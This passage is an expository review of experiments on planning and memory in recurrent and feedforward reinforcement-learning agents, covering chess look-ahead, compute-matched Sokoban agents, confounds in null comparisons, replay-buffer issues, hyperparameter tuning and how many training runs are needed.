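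Jenner and colleagues tested the network on 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the player makes a winning move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up move. They replaced the network's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this in a middle layer, at the square where the follow-up move would land, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing it at the most influential of the squares with no special role in the puzzle lowered them by only 0.55.

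They also found a component that often passes information from the square where the follow-up move lands to the square where the first move lands. Cutting this link, one of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could read out the follow-up move with 92% accuracy.

This is strong evidence that one pass through a feedforward network can make use of future moves. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, so their results don't show how often the network relies on it in ordinary positions. They also examined only the best line of play, whereas a planner should consider alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network processed information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered several lines of play, but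 that its look-ahead varied greatly from one position to another.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) later found, in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, that this look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Its playing strength rose slowly through the middle layers, then jumped from 1,082 to 2,268 Elo over the last four. In 8,648 puzzles, however, an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described were still present in these puzzles, though their causal effects were somewhat weaker.

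In about two thirds of these failures, the network chose a quiet move over the winning one, which was usually a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's activity to counteract this bias toward safe moves, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A feedforward network can therefore calculate a good continuation and still choose another move because of a general bias.

Leela's training also limits what these findings can show about model-free agents. The network learned to match how often a search program that knows the rules of chess had explored each move. Guez and colleagues asked their readers to imagine a network trained to copy a planner, and Leela is a real example. The chess results show that layers can look ahead, but not that training on reward alone would teach them to.

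### Layers and carried state at equal cost

The Sokoban experiment that Anokhin and colleagues published in September 2026 is a fairer comparison of layers with memory, because both kinds of agent did about the same amount of computation per move. The agents consisted of convolutional LSTM blocks, and the researchers estimated the work done before each move as

$$W \approx L \cdot E \cdot C(d)$$

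where $L$ is the number of layers, $E$ is the number of blocks working side by side in each layer, and $C(d)$ is the cost of a block of width $d$. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the cost. Four layers with one block of width 64 therefore cost about as much as eight layers with two blocks of width 32. An agent with more layers had to have fewer or narrower blocks, so depth was no longer free.

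For each of three budgets, they trained agents with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers, with and without state carried between moves. These are the best results for each type after 50 million steps, averaged over three training runs per setting:

| Budget | Carried state: layers | Mean return | Levels solved | No carried state: layers | Mean return | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 9.2 | 92.7% | 8 | 5.9 | 74.6% |
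| Medium | 4 | 9.8 | 96.7% | 8 | 8.4 | 86.7% |
| Large | 2 | 10.2 | 98.5% | 16 | 9.4 | 93.0% |

The agents with carried state did better at every budget and needed fewer layers. Three runs is a small sample, but the differences between the two types in this table are much larger than the variation between runs. The best depth is less certain, because at the large budget agents with carried state did almost equally well with two layers and with four.

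The gap was largest with one layer, where agents with carried state solved 86% to 96% of levels, depending on the budget, and agents without it solved 3% to 5%. The loss of memory is probably not the only cause. The small DRC that Guez and colleagues used to select medium levels also had one layer and no carried state, but it solved about 95% of ordinary levels. Its final stage had separate weights for every square, so it could relate distant parts of the board there. The agents in the newer study pool their activity over the whole board before choosing a move, which loses much of the information about where things are. They have to combine information from distant squares before pooling, and each layer moves information by only about one square. Carried state lets the information keep travelling during later moves.

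Memory didn't always help agents with 16 layers. At the large budget, those without carried state solved 93.0% of levels, while those with it solved 88.6%. The cause may be training, which had to propagate errors in the recurrent agents back through as many as 20 time steps of 16 layers each, or 320 layers in all. Anokhin and colleagues acknowledge that such networks may be harder to train. The best recurrent agents may therefore have been shallow partly because the deep ones learned badly. The main result still holds, since the shallow recurrent agents outperformed the best deep feedforward ones.

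The short training is a more serious limit. The agents trained for only fifty million steps, and in the older Sokoban experiments the ResNet made up most of its deficit on ordinary levels after that point. The study is good evidence that agents carrying state need fewer layers this early in training, but the feedforward agents might have come much closer after a billion steps.

The LSTM blocks may also have put the agents without memory at a disadvantage. These agents had the same gates as the others, but their memory cells always started from zero, so the forget gate had nothing to keep or erase. About a quarter of each block's gate calculation was therefore wasted but still counted towards the budget. The researchers' simpler agents avoid this problem because they have no memory cells, and their recurrent and feedforward versions differ only in one connection between time steps. They showed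 the same pattern at the small and medium budgets. Of the comparisons between recurrent and feedforward agents described here, this one comes closest to changing memory alone.

The probes that Anokhin and colleagues trained suggest that the shallow agents continued a plan from move to move. Each probe made a prediction only when its confidence was high enough for about 93% accuracy. The route that the probes could read from the two-layer network soon caught up with the route from the four-layer network. The route from a one-layer network gained on that from an eight-layer network but never quite caught up, although the two networks solved almost the same share of levels.

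One would expect this if the shallow networks finished their plans while walking. The routes also get shorter as a level goes on, which could bring the networks' scores closer together, but this probably doesn't explain such a quick change. The researchers used one trained network of each depth and didn't alter the routes to see whether the agents would follow the new ones. The evidence that such routes control an agent's moves still comes from the earlier experiments on the DRC.

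The saving also appears in language modelling. When Anokhin and colleagues trained networks to predict the next word or part of a word, a recurrent network with two layers did about as well as an ordinary transformer with 16. They expect state carried between steps to replace layers only when successive steps belong to the same problem and some of them are easy. An agent walking down a corridor, for example, can use the time to work out its next push. If it had to solve a new puzzle at every step, it would have no unfinished work to carry forward, and only more computation within each step would help.

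## Why can recurrent and feedforward agents score the same for reasons unrelated to planning?

In some experiments, recurrent and feedforward agents show no clear difference in score. This *null comparison* might mean that both agents plan, since a deep feedforward network can look ahead within a single time step. The scores can also match when neither agent plans, or when the two agents solve the task in different ways. In many cases, the scores match because of the task or how the experimenters measured success.

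### Tasks where memory has nothing to add

Remembering a hidden fact can raise an agent's score only if knowing that fact would help. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls a task *memory-improvable* if agents with more information about the state do measurably better than agents with less, when other factors such as training method and network size are roughly equal. An experimenter can check this before training any recurrent agent. If a feedforward agent does no better when it can see the hidden information, remembering that information would not raise a recurrent agent's score either.

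Their example is the game Battleship. The agent fires at a 10 by 10 grid until it has hit all 14 squares of four hidden ships. It loses 1 for each shot and gains 100 for finishing. An experimenter can give it three amounts of information:

- whether the last shot hit;
- a grid of all the hits and misses so far;
- the positions of the ships as well.

A recurrent agent that gets only the first kind of information could rebuild the grid of hits and misses, because the grid depends only on past shots. It couldn't work out the ships' exact positions, because past shots don't reveal where an untouched ship is. An agent that sees the ships can finish in 14 shots and score 86, which memory can't guarantee. The grid is therefore a fairer standard than the ships' positions for judging a memory. Tao and colleagues set their ceiling at the score of a program that fires as well as possible given the shots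 so far. All three kinds of agent they trained with memory scored between the agent without memory and this ceiling.

A task can appear to test only memory even though memory doesn't improve scores on it in practice. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) built two versions of each of ten games, one that shows the agent everything it needs and one that hides part of it. In one game, Autoencode, the agent has to reproduce a sequence it has seen. On the easy level, a feedforward agent and a recurrent agent each scored 0.26 with everything visible and 0.27 with part of it hidden. Something other than missing information limited both agents, so their equal scores don't show whether the recurrent agent remembered the sequence.

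Whether more information helps also depends on the agent and its training. In the Arcade version of Battleship, one recurrent agent scored 0.60 on the hardest level with part of the state hidden, but 0.47 with the full state visible. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a game is memory-improvable just because its rules hide information or because another team found that it was.

Recurrent and feedforward agents can score about the same when memory adds little, as in an early comparison on Atari games. Hausknecht and Stone compared their recurrent network, DRQN, with the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which receives the last four screens. Scores differed significantly in only two of nine games. DRQN won Frostbite by 2,875 to 519, and DQN won Beam Rider by 6,923 to 3,269. Hausknecht and Stone hadn't expected DRQN to win overall, because four screens already contain everything an agent needs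 in these games. For example, two screens are enough to show how fast a ball is moving.

They then blanked each screen with a probability of one half. In this flickering version of Pong, DQN received the last ten screens, the same number of steps that DRQN's training errors flowed back through. The chance that at least two of the ten are visible is

$$1 - \frac{1 + 10}{2^{10}} \approx 0.99$$

so DQN could still work out the ball's speed almost all the time. DRQN nevertheless won at Pong by 12.1 to −9.9, probably because it made better use of the available information. Across ten flickering games, Hausknecht and Stone found no systematic improvement from recurrence. Their experiments compare two ways of giving an agent a short memory, so the overall null result is not evidence that memory is useless.

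Memory improvability also covers only memory for missing facts, not memory for unfinished computation. A task can therefore fail Tao and colleagues' test, as Sokoban presumably would, and still be useful for studying planning.

### When the agent stores information in the world

An agent without recurrent state can sometimes use its surroundings as a memory. Suppose the corridor with the road sign were two cells wide, and the agent could see which side it was on. A feedforward agent could walk along the north side after a north sign and along the south side after a south sign. At the junction, it would always choose correctly by turning towards the side it was on. The proof that such an agent can't beat 50% doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the junction looks the same whatever the sign was, and in the wide corridor the agent's own movements make the junction look different.

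Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found that a trained agent had learned a trick of this kind. Each agent moved its gaze around a screen. A red cue flashed, followed 10 to 100 frames later by a yellow one. The agent then had to wait for the same length of time before looking at a target. Nothing on the screen showed how much time had passed, so the task seems to require an internal clock.

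The feedforward agent learned the task anyway. After the red cue, its gaze moved along a fixed path. When the yellow cue appeared, its gaze switched to another path that led to the target. The gaze travelled further during longer intervals, so its position indicated how much time had passed. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", after a biological term for coordination through changes to the environment.

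A simplified version shows why this requires no memory in the network. Suppose the gaze starts at the left end of a row and moves one place to the right in every frame. At the yellow cue it drops to the row below, then moves one place to the left in every frame, and from the left end it jumps to the target. If the interval was 30 frames, the gaze is 30 places along when the yellow cue appears, and it takes 30 frames to come back. The correct movement $a$ always depends only on the gaze's position $p_t$ and any cue $c_t$ that is flashing, both of which the agent can see:

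$$p_{t+1} = p_t + a(p_t, c_t)$$

This has the same form as the update of a recurrent state, except that the stored number is a place on the screen.

Both agents kept time, but only the one with an LSTM did so inside its network. It kept its gaze near the centre while the first interval passed. The main pattern of activity in its memory cells rose steadily until the yellow cue, then fell back to its starting level over an equal time.

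The LSTM agent was almost perfectly accurate, while the feedforward agent learned more slowly and its timing varied more. The feedforward agent also waited too long after the shortest intervals and not long enough after the longest, and it did worse on intervals it hadn't trained on. An experimenter who asked only whether each agent could learn the task would have missed these differences.

Deverett and colleagues also tested the effect of limiting how far back a reward could influence learning. When they calculated the reinforcement-learning updates over stretches of 10 frames instead of 100, the feedforward agent did much worse but the LSTM agent did not. This makes sense if the feedforward agent stores information by acting, because it must learn where to move its gaze early in a trial from a reward that comes much later. The LSTM can also learn from errors that flow back through its recurrent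 state.

The recurrent agent's success doesn't prove that training built its memory, either. An agent learned the task just as well when its LSTM weights stayed at their random initial values and only the rest of the network trained. The random LSTM evidently kept enough information about elapsed time for the later layers to use.

Information stored in the environment also complicates experiments on planning. A feedforward agent can continue a sensible sequence of actions by reading its progress from the Sokoban board or the Crafter inventory, even though its network keeps no information between steps.

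### Similar behaviour from different mechanisms

Agents can also behave alike without sharing a mechanism. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a task that neuroscientists often give to monkeys. The agent watches a cloud of dots, some of which drift together to the left or right while the others reappear at random. At each step it can answer "left" or "right", or wait. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, discounted so that quicker answers are worth more, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

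Some agents had a layer of 128 LSTM units, and others had a feedforward layer of the same size. Both received the last four frames, so the feedforward agents could detect motion but had no access to earlier frames.

The LSTM made little apparent difference to behaviour. The recurrent and feedforward agents showed similar patterns of choices and response times as the motion became clearer, and the feedforward agents learned the task faster. Both kinds of agent beat a program that judged the direction from a single sample of motion. That program was right 80.3% of the time, while the recurrent agents averaged 93.3%.

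The agents' internal activity differed. In the recurrent agents, about 73% of the LSTM units built up activity at a rate that depended on the strength of the motion, as one would expect if the network were adding up evidence. In the feedforward agent that Wispinski and colleagues show, information about the decision appeared only on the last step. They conclude that the agents without an LSTM waited for one extreme sample of motion and acted on that alone.

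It may seem odd that an agent using one sample could beat a program that also used one. But the agent can choose which sample to act on, because it can wait for a clear one. Suppose that when the dots move right, 20% of samples look strongly rightward, 2% look strongly leftward and the rest are uninformative, with the percentages reversed when they move left. These invented numbers give the following results, with a discount factor of 0.99 per sample:

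| Strategy | Needs memory | Accuracy | Average number of samples | Average discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after the first sample, guessing if it is uninformative | no | 59% | 1 | 0.58 |
| Wait for one strong sample | no | 91% | 4.5 | 0.87 |
| Wait until strong samples for one side lead by two | yes | 99% | 10.9 | 0.89 |

An agent that waits for one strong sample earns almost as much reward as one that keeps a tally, because it is less accurate but quicker. An experimenter who recorded only the reward might well find no difference between them. Accuracy and response times would distinguish the mechanisms in this example, but in the real experiment those were similar too, so the researchers had to look inside the networks.

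The activity of units during the task is fairly good evidence for two mechanisms, but it isn't conclusive because Wispinski and colleagues don't report changing that activity to see whether the agents' answers changed. Neither proposed mechanism involves planning. Both extract information about what the dots are doing, which the agent can turn into an answer by a fixed rule.

An LSTM didn't ensure that an agent would add up evidence. Wispinski and colleagues trained another group of recurrent agents only on dots that all moved together. When tested on the noisy version, these agents were on average no more accurate than the program that used one sample. A single sample had been enough throughout training, so the agents didn't need to learn to combine several.

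Agents that score similarly under ordinary conditions can still differ in how well they cope with missing information, and testing them under new conditions can reveal this. Hausknecht and Stone trained DRQN and DQN on normal Atari games, where the two scored similarly, then tested them with some of the screens blanked. Both got worse, but DRQN kept more of its original score at every rate of blanking.

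### Ceilings, floors and mazes that need no plan

A test can't distinguish two agents if both score almost perfectly. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 kinds of network on a collection of partially observable tasks, where the highest possible score was 1. On the easiest version of a maze-escape task, a recurrent network (a GRU) scored 0.959 and a feedforward network scored 0.961. Even a much better memory could have raised either score by only about 0.04.

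When success rates are close to 100%, differences between agents can be easier to see in their failure rates. For example, the ResNet that scored only three points below the DRC on ordinary Sokoban levels failed four times as often.

A test that is too hard has the same problem, because when every agent fails, equal scores aren't evidence about what any of them can remember. In the Arcade version of Tetris, agents with four kinds of recurrent memory all scored between −0.99 and −0.98 at every difficulty level, whether or not part of the game was hidden.

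Other tests leave plenty of room for improvement but reward the wrong skill. In another maze task from *POPGym*, the agent had to explore as much of the maze as it could. On the hardest version, the feedforward network scored 0.858 and an LSTM scored −0.206. The feedforward network did best on almost all the maze tasks.

Morad and colleagues suggest that the feedforward agent learned to follow walls. In a maze without loops, an explorer that always keeps a wall on the same side will eventually visit every passage. It only needs to see the nearby walls and know which way it is heading, which it can work out from its last move. A strict wall-follower can get stuck circling a loop, but trained agents usually act with some randomness, which can get them out.

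An agent can find its way through an unfamiliar maze without planning, by following walls instead of comparing routes. If a recurrent and a feedforward agent both do this, they will earn similar scores whether or not either could plan. The blind navigation agents mostly followed walls, even though they had useful memories.

### When the recurrent agent wins for another reason

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and credit memory with an advantage that came from something else. Tao and colleagues trained agents to control simulated walking robots. A robot's full state includes the positions and speeds of its joints, and the researchers hid one or the other. In two cases, recurrent agents that received only the positions did better than feedforward agents that received the full state.

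A recurrent agent can estimate a joint's speed by comparing its position at different times. But if this were its only advantage, it should at best have matched an equally well-trained agent that could observe the speeds directly. Some of its lead must have come from something else, perhaps from the recurrent network being easier to train on this problem. Tao and colleagues even used recurrent networks for some of the agents that didn't need to recover missing information, because these networks learned better than feedforward ones.

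Wang, He and colleagues propose two measurements that help separate such effects. Let $R$ be the score of a recurrent agent and $F$ the score of a similar feedforward agent, each on a fully visible version of a task and on a partly hidden one. They define

$$\text{memory bias} = R_{\text{visible}} - F_{\text{visible}}$$
$$\text{observability gap} = R_{\text{visible}} - R_{\text{hidden}}$$

The memory bias is the effect of adding a recurrent network when the agent has no missing information to recover. The observability gap is how much the recurrent agent still loses when information is hidden. A third quantity, $F_{\text{visible}} - F_{\text{hidden}}$, is how much the feedforward agent loses, which is close to what Tao and colleagues measure. It follows that

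$$R_{\text{hidden}} - F_{\text{hidden}} = (F_{\text{visible}} - F_{\text{hidden}}) + \text{memory bias} - \text{observability gap}$$

An ordinary comparison measures the left-hand side, which can be zero even when memory works well. Suppose hiding information lowers the feedforward agent's score by 0.3 and the recurrent agent's by only 0.1, and the memory bias is −0.2. The two agents then score the same on the hidden version, even though the recurrent agent lost only a third as much. If hiding information instead lowers neither agent's score and the bias is +0.2, the recurrent agent scores 0.2 higher for reasons other than remembering hidden information.

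The effects can cancel out. Averaged over all the partly hidden games, two recurrent designs scored 0.469 and 0.471. The first design had a smaller observability gap, by 0.090, so it recovered hidden information better, but its memory bias was worse by 0.091. The average bias was negative for every design that Wang, He and colleagues tested, whereas the robots in the study by Tao and colleagues seemed to benefit from recurrence for other reasons. Experimenters therefore have to measure the bias for each task because they can't assume its direction.

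An agent can also depend on its memory without benefiting from it. Wang, He and colleagues measured how strongly each past screen affected an agent's current estimates of value. Older screens had a substantial influence even when the current screen contained everything relevant. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, adding noise to a single screen could change the agent's choice 100 steps later. An effect of past screens on behaviour is therefore not enough to show that an agent's memory is useful, much less that the agent has a plan.

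Even when memory improves an agent's score, the agent may be remembering something simpler than the experimenter intended. In Count Recall, another task in *POPGym*, the agent sees a stream of values and has to report how often a particular one has appeared. On the medium level, the GRU scored −0.528 and the feedforward network −0.907, but a feedforward network that also received the current step number scored −0.519. Counts tend to rise during an episode, so the step number alone allows a reasonable guess, and the GRU may have tracked nothing else. On the easy level, an LSTM scored 0.509 and the network with the step number −0.409, so the LSTM evidently remembered something about the values themselves.

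### What a null comparison can rule out

A well-measured null comparison makes it unlikely that recurrent state gave a large overall advantage on that score, for those agents and after that training. (Poor training or too few runs can hide an advantage as well.) What else it rules out depends on why the scores match:

| Why the scores match | What the result counts against | What it leaves open |
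|---|---|---|
| The agent is missing no useful information | A large benefit from carrying unfinished computation forward | Whether either agent plans within a single step |
| The world stores the information | The idea that the task requires internal memory | Whether the recurrent agent also stores it internally |
| Different mechanisms earn similar rewards | The idea that one mechanism is much better for this task | What the recurrent state contains and how the agent uses it |
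| Both agents are near the ceiling | The idea that the feedforward agent can't do the task | Which agent would do better on a harder version |
| Both agents are near the floor | The idea that recurrent state is enough for success | Whether the recurrent agent remembers anything useful |
| A simple rule solves the task | The idea that a good score requires a plan | Whether either agent would plan if it had to |
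| A benefit and a cost cancel out | A net advantage from adding the recurrent network | How much hidden information the agent recovers |

Equal scores are much more informative when researchers can prove how well an agent without memory could do. In the original narrow corridor, such an agent can score at most 50%. If a recurrent agent also scores 50%, its turns at the junction don't depend on the sign, even if a probe can decode the sign's direction from its recurrent state. If the recurrent and feedforward agents both score 100%, the current observation must reveal where the goal is.

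There is no general limit on how well an agent can score without planning, since rote learning can match any planner in a small enough task. Two agents can therefore score the same whether both, neither, or only one of them plans.

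## When does a missing difference reflect poor training or too few runs?

A recurrent agent may also score no better than a feedforward one because it never learned to use its memory, or because the experiment included too few training runs to detect the benefit. In both cases, memory could help with the task even though the experiment found no difference.

### Errors that never reach the event

A limit on how far back errors can flow, such as DRQN's ten steps, can keep an agent from learning to remember earlier events. The limit is tightest, at one step, for an agent that learns from each step as it arrives and then discards it. Farr, Reddi and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, tested such agents on a task much like the corridor. The agent sees one of two cues, then a series of uninformative observations,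 and earns a reward for reproducing the cue at the end. With delays longer than 16 steps, a GRU and a feedforward network both scored close to zero. An experimenter who compared only these two agents might have concluded that recurrence doesn't help, even though the task is impossible without memory.

Farr and colleagues also trained a simpler recurrent network in two ways. With one-step errors it failed past 16 steps like the others. With a method called real-time recurrent learning, it stayed near the maximum score up to 48 steps and got worse by 64. This method keeps a running record of how the recurrent weights $\psi$ have influenced the current state:

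$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial \psi} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \psi} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial h_{t-1}}{\partial \psi}$$

The first term is the weights' influence through the latest step, and the second carries forward their influence through earlier steps. When an error occurs, the program can use this record instead of going back through past steps. For an ordinary recurrent network with $n$ units, the computation per update grows with $n^4$, so Farr and colleagues made the method practical by using units that each feed back only to themselves. Since the network was the same in both cases, the difference must have come from the training method.

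Memory can still help when the errors are cut off, though. Li, Huang and Duan (2026), in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, trained a simulated drone to follow a moving target without observing its own velocity. When the drone's network could read only the current step, its tracking error was 107% higher than with full memory. When it could read its stored history but no errors flowed back into that history, the tracking error was 34% higher. About two thirds of the benefit of memory therefore remained, presumably because the network stored useful information even though it wasn't trained to do so. These networks were transformers, and they learned from errors that flowed through the simulator's equations of motion, so the exact figures don't apply to model-free recurrent agents.

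### Old memories in a replay buffer

Deep Q-learning agents usually keep past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. Unlike a feedforward network, a recurrent network needs a starting recurrent state as well as the stored observations, and neither of the two obvious choices for that state is quite right.

The training program can set the recurrent state to zero, as in DRQN's random starts. But if a sample from the corridor task begins after the sign, the network's state at the junction contains no information about the sign, so the sample can't teach the network to use it. The program can instead save the recurrent state with each observation, but the saved state becomes outdated as training changes the network's weights. Suppose an early version of the network stored "north" as +1, and the current version stores it as −1. In a sample where the sign pointed north,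 the saved +1 now means "south". The agent turned north and received a reward, so the update teaches the network to turn north when its memory indicates south.

*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) examines this problem and introduces R2D2, an agent that reduces it in two ways. R2D2 starts from the saved state, which is usually better than starting from zero. It also uses a *burn-in*, in which the current network processes some earlier steps from the sample only to update its state, then learns from the steps that follow. R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on 57 Atari games, but that figure is for the whole agent, not these two remedies alone.

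A burn-in can correct a saved state only by using information in the replayed observations. If these include the road sign, the current network can store the sign again. If the sign came earlier, the burn-in contains only identical corridor cells, and the network cannot correct the stale bit. Saved states and burn-ins are therefore least reliable for the longest memories, which experimenters often want to test.

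Researchers still use variations on these remedies. An Atari agent in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) processes 160 steps of context, which serves much the same purpose as a burn-in. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) saves the recurrent state with each step but uses the network's latest initial state when a sample begins at the start of an episode.

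Agents without a replay buffer can have a similar problem. Farr and colleagues use a running record that combines influences calculated with older weights. They found that the record's error grew as the agent had to remember further back, from 4 steps to 8 and then 16. A mathematical correction reduced the error, and at 16 steps it also seemed to speed up learning.

### Missing inputs and untuned settings

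A network can't remember information it never receives, and this can include the agent's own actions. When an agent chooses randomly according to its action probabilities, the random draw happens outside the network, so the network doesn't automatically receive the chosen action. If the controls might be reversed, an agent that doesn't get its previous action as an input can see that it moved left but may not know whether it tried to go left or right.

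Past rewards can also help an agent infer what it can't observe. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, trained recurrent agents to control a walking robot whose speed they couldn't observe. Adding past rewards to the inputs raised the score from 982 to 1,345, probably because the rewards helped the agents infer the robot's speed.

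Other researchers had reported that recurrent model-free agents did worse than more specialised methods on partially observable tasks. Ni and colleagues found that almost no two of these earlier teams had built their recurrent agents in the same way. Ni's team tested several design choices and carefully tuned its own agent, which did better than specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments.

The table shows how much a single change could matter. TD3 and SAC are actor-critic methods that learn from stored experience, and sequence length is the number of steps in each stretch of experience used for training.

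| Change | Task | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 to SAC | Four-legged robot, speeds hidden | 311 | 2,124 |
| LSTM to GRU | Walking robot with varying physics, worst cases | 766 | 931 |
| Sequence length 64 to 5 | Walking robot, positions hidden | 121 | 264 |
| Sequence length 64 to 5 | Hopping robot with unfamiliar physics | 0.292 | 0.415 |
| Sequence length 64 to 400 | Running robot with an unknown target speed | −85.2 | −74.6 |

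Ni and colleagues chose the environments where each change made the largest difference, so these effects aren't typical. Switching between an LSTM and a GRU usually mattered little. But in the first row, a recurrent agent's score changed almost sevenfold without any change to its memory.

The score more than doubled when the sequence length fell from 64 to 5. This result is more surprising, because an agent that sees only speeds has to add them up over time to estimate positions, so one might expect longer sequences to help. Short sequences may have made the network easier to train, and this could have mattered more than how far back it could learn to remember.

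Sharing a recurrent network between the actor and critic can also prevent learning. An agent with a shared network failed to learn either of two simple tasks, whereas agents with separate networks did learn. Ni and colleagues suggest that the critic's errors dominated training because they were much larger than the actor's.

Poor tuning can also weaken the agents that recurrent agents are compared with. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, agents that could see all the hidden information often did worse than the recurrent agents. They attribute this to using the settings that worked best for the recurrent agents, and expect that with further tuning the fully informed agents would do better than the recurrent ones. Using a recurrent agent's settings for a feedforward agent could likewise make memory look more useful than it is.

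### A dispute over tuning

In *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023), Beck, Vuorio and colleagues objected to part of this comparison. Six of the 21 environments tested meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), where the agent has to work out in each episode which task it faces. They pointed out that Ni and colleagues had compared their recurrent agent with only one specialised meta-RL method, and had spent extra computation on tuning the recurrent agent, including choices they hadn't tuned for its rival. Despite this extra tuning, the recurrent agent clearly won in only one of the four harder environments and clearly lost in two.

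These objections are reasonable, and Ni and colleagues had themselves reported the two losses. The objections apply to the claim that ordinary recurrent agents match specialised ones in meta-reinforcement learning, but not to the finding that design choices matter, for which Beck and colleagues provide more evidence.

The study compared four specialised methods with two recurrent ones, giving each the same tuning budget. In the ordinary recurrent agent, the policy network receives the recurrent state as an input. In the other, the recurrent state goes into a *hypernetwork*, which outputs the weights of the policy network, so the agent's experience can change the whole rule that turns observations into actions. The ordinary recurrent agent failed to learn in two of the robot environments, while the hypernetwork agent did well in both. The hypernetwork agent also had the best results overall,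 although two specialised methods were each slightly ahead on one measure in the environment with the most varied physics.

Both agents had recurrent memory, so the ordinary agent's failure doesn't show that memory was useless in those environments. Beck and colleagues think hypernetworks may help by keeping what the agent learns for one task from interfering with what it learns for another. If so, an agent might remember which task it faces and still act badly because its policy network can't use that information well.

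### Settings that seem unrelated to memory

Some training settings that affect performance have no obvious connection with memory. Tao and colleagues trained an agent in either 64 or 256 copies of a maze at once, keeping the total amount of experience the same. With 256 copies, there were fewer updates but each used more experience, and performance was generally better. They also trained networks with 32, 64 and 256 units per layer to control a walking robot from speeds alone. Wider networks did better, though the benefit shrank as width increased.

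Giving two agents the same default settings may be unfair if their best settings differ. In a corridor task with a hallway ten cells long, Tao and colleagues tried four step sizes for each agent. The recurrent agent did best with 0.0025, ten times the default, while the feedforward agent did best with the default. Using the default for both would have given only the feedforward agent its best step size.

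Tao and colleagues think something like this happened with the game Battleship. Results from *POPGym* had suggested that memory doesn't help in Battleship, but it did in their own experiments. They attribute this to differences in tuning and test methods, noting that many earlier studies used PPO's default settings. This is plausible, but they didn't repeat the earlier experiment with only the settings changed.

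If an experimenter tunes an agent by trying 24 settings and reports the best score, some of that score is luck, and an agent tuned over more settings has more chances at a lucky score. Tao and colleagues therefore used a small number of runs to pick each agent's best settings, then trained each agent 30 more times with those settings and reported the new results.

Tao and colleagues recommend using the corridor to check whether a recurrent agent can learn any memory at all, because the best possible score there is known exactly. An agent that fails there with a short hallway probably has a training problem, so its failure on a harder task is weak evidence about that task. Another check, from *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (2025), is to rebuild a trained agent's recurrent state before every action, using only its last few observations. If this doesn't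 lower the score in a task that requires older information, the agent hasn't learned to use that information.

### Five runs or thirty

Even well-tuned agents vary from one training run to the next, because each run starts with different random weights and collects different experience. Suppose we train $n$ agents of each kind, and their scores have a standard deviation of $s$ points between runs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two averages extends on either side by

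$$t\, s\, \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $t$ is a number from a standard table, slightly above 2 in this example. With $s = 10$ and five runs per agent, this is $2.31 \times 6.3$, or about 15 points. With 30 runs it is $2.00 \times 2.6$, or about 5 points.

| Runs per agent | 95% interval | Chance of detecting a true advantage of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±14.6 | 29% |
| 10 | ±9.4 | 56% |
| 30 | ±5.2 | 97% |
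| 100 | ±2.8 | almost 100% |

The figures in the last column are correct if scores follow a bell curve and the experimenter uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If memory adds 10 points, an experiment with five runs per agent will fail to detect the difference about 70% of the time.

"Not significant" therefore doesn't mean "equal". Suppose the recurrent agents score 4 points higher on average. With five runs, the interval is about −11 to 19, so memory could lower the score substantially, not change it, or raise it substantially. With 30 runs, the interval is about −1 to 9. The difference still isn't significant, but we can now rule out an advantage of 10 points or more.

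Testing each trained agent on more episodes doesn't make up for having too few training runs. If five agents each play 10,000 levels, we know very accurately how good those five are, but we still have only five examples of what training produces. Li, Huang and Duan therefore treat the training run as the unit of analysis, and they note that an interval that includes zero doesn't settle whether an effect is positive or negative. They also reduce noise by giving every version of the network the same starting weights and the same sequence of training data within a run. If luck affects two versions alike, much of it cancels out when they are compared.

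Averages can also mislead if training sometimes succeeds completely and sometimes fails completely. Suppose a recurrent agent learns to store the road sign in 30% of runs and otherwise guesses. The chance that five runs all fail, leaving no sign of memory, is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. With 30 runs, the chance is about 1 in 44,000. Even if one of five runs succeeded, the interquartile mean, which Farr and colleagues report over five runs, would hide it by leaving out the top and bottom quarter of results. That is sensible for describing typical performance, but one clear success is enough to show that training can produce the memory.

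### How to show that two agents are about equal

An ordinary significance test assumes that the agents do not differ and checks whether the data contradict this. A small, noisy experiment often fails to contradict it even when the agents do differ. An *equivalence test* instead assumes that the agents differ by an important amount, and it supports "no difference" only if the data rule this out.

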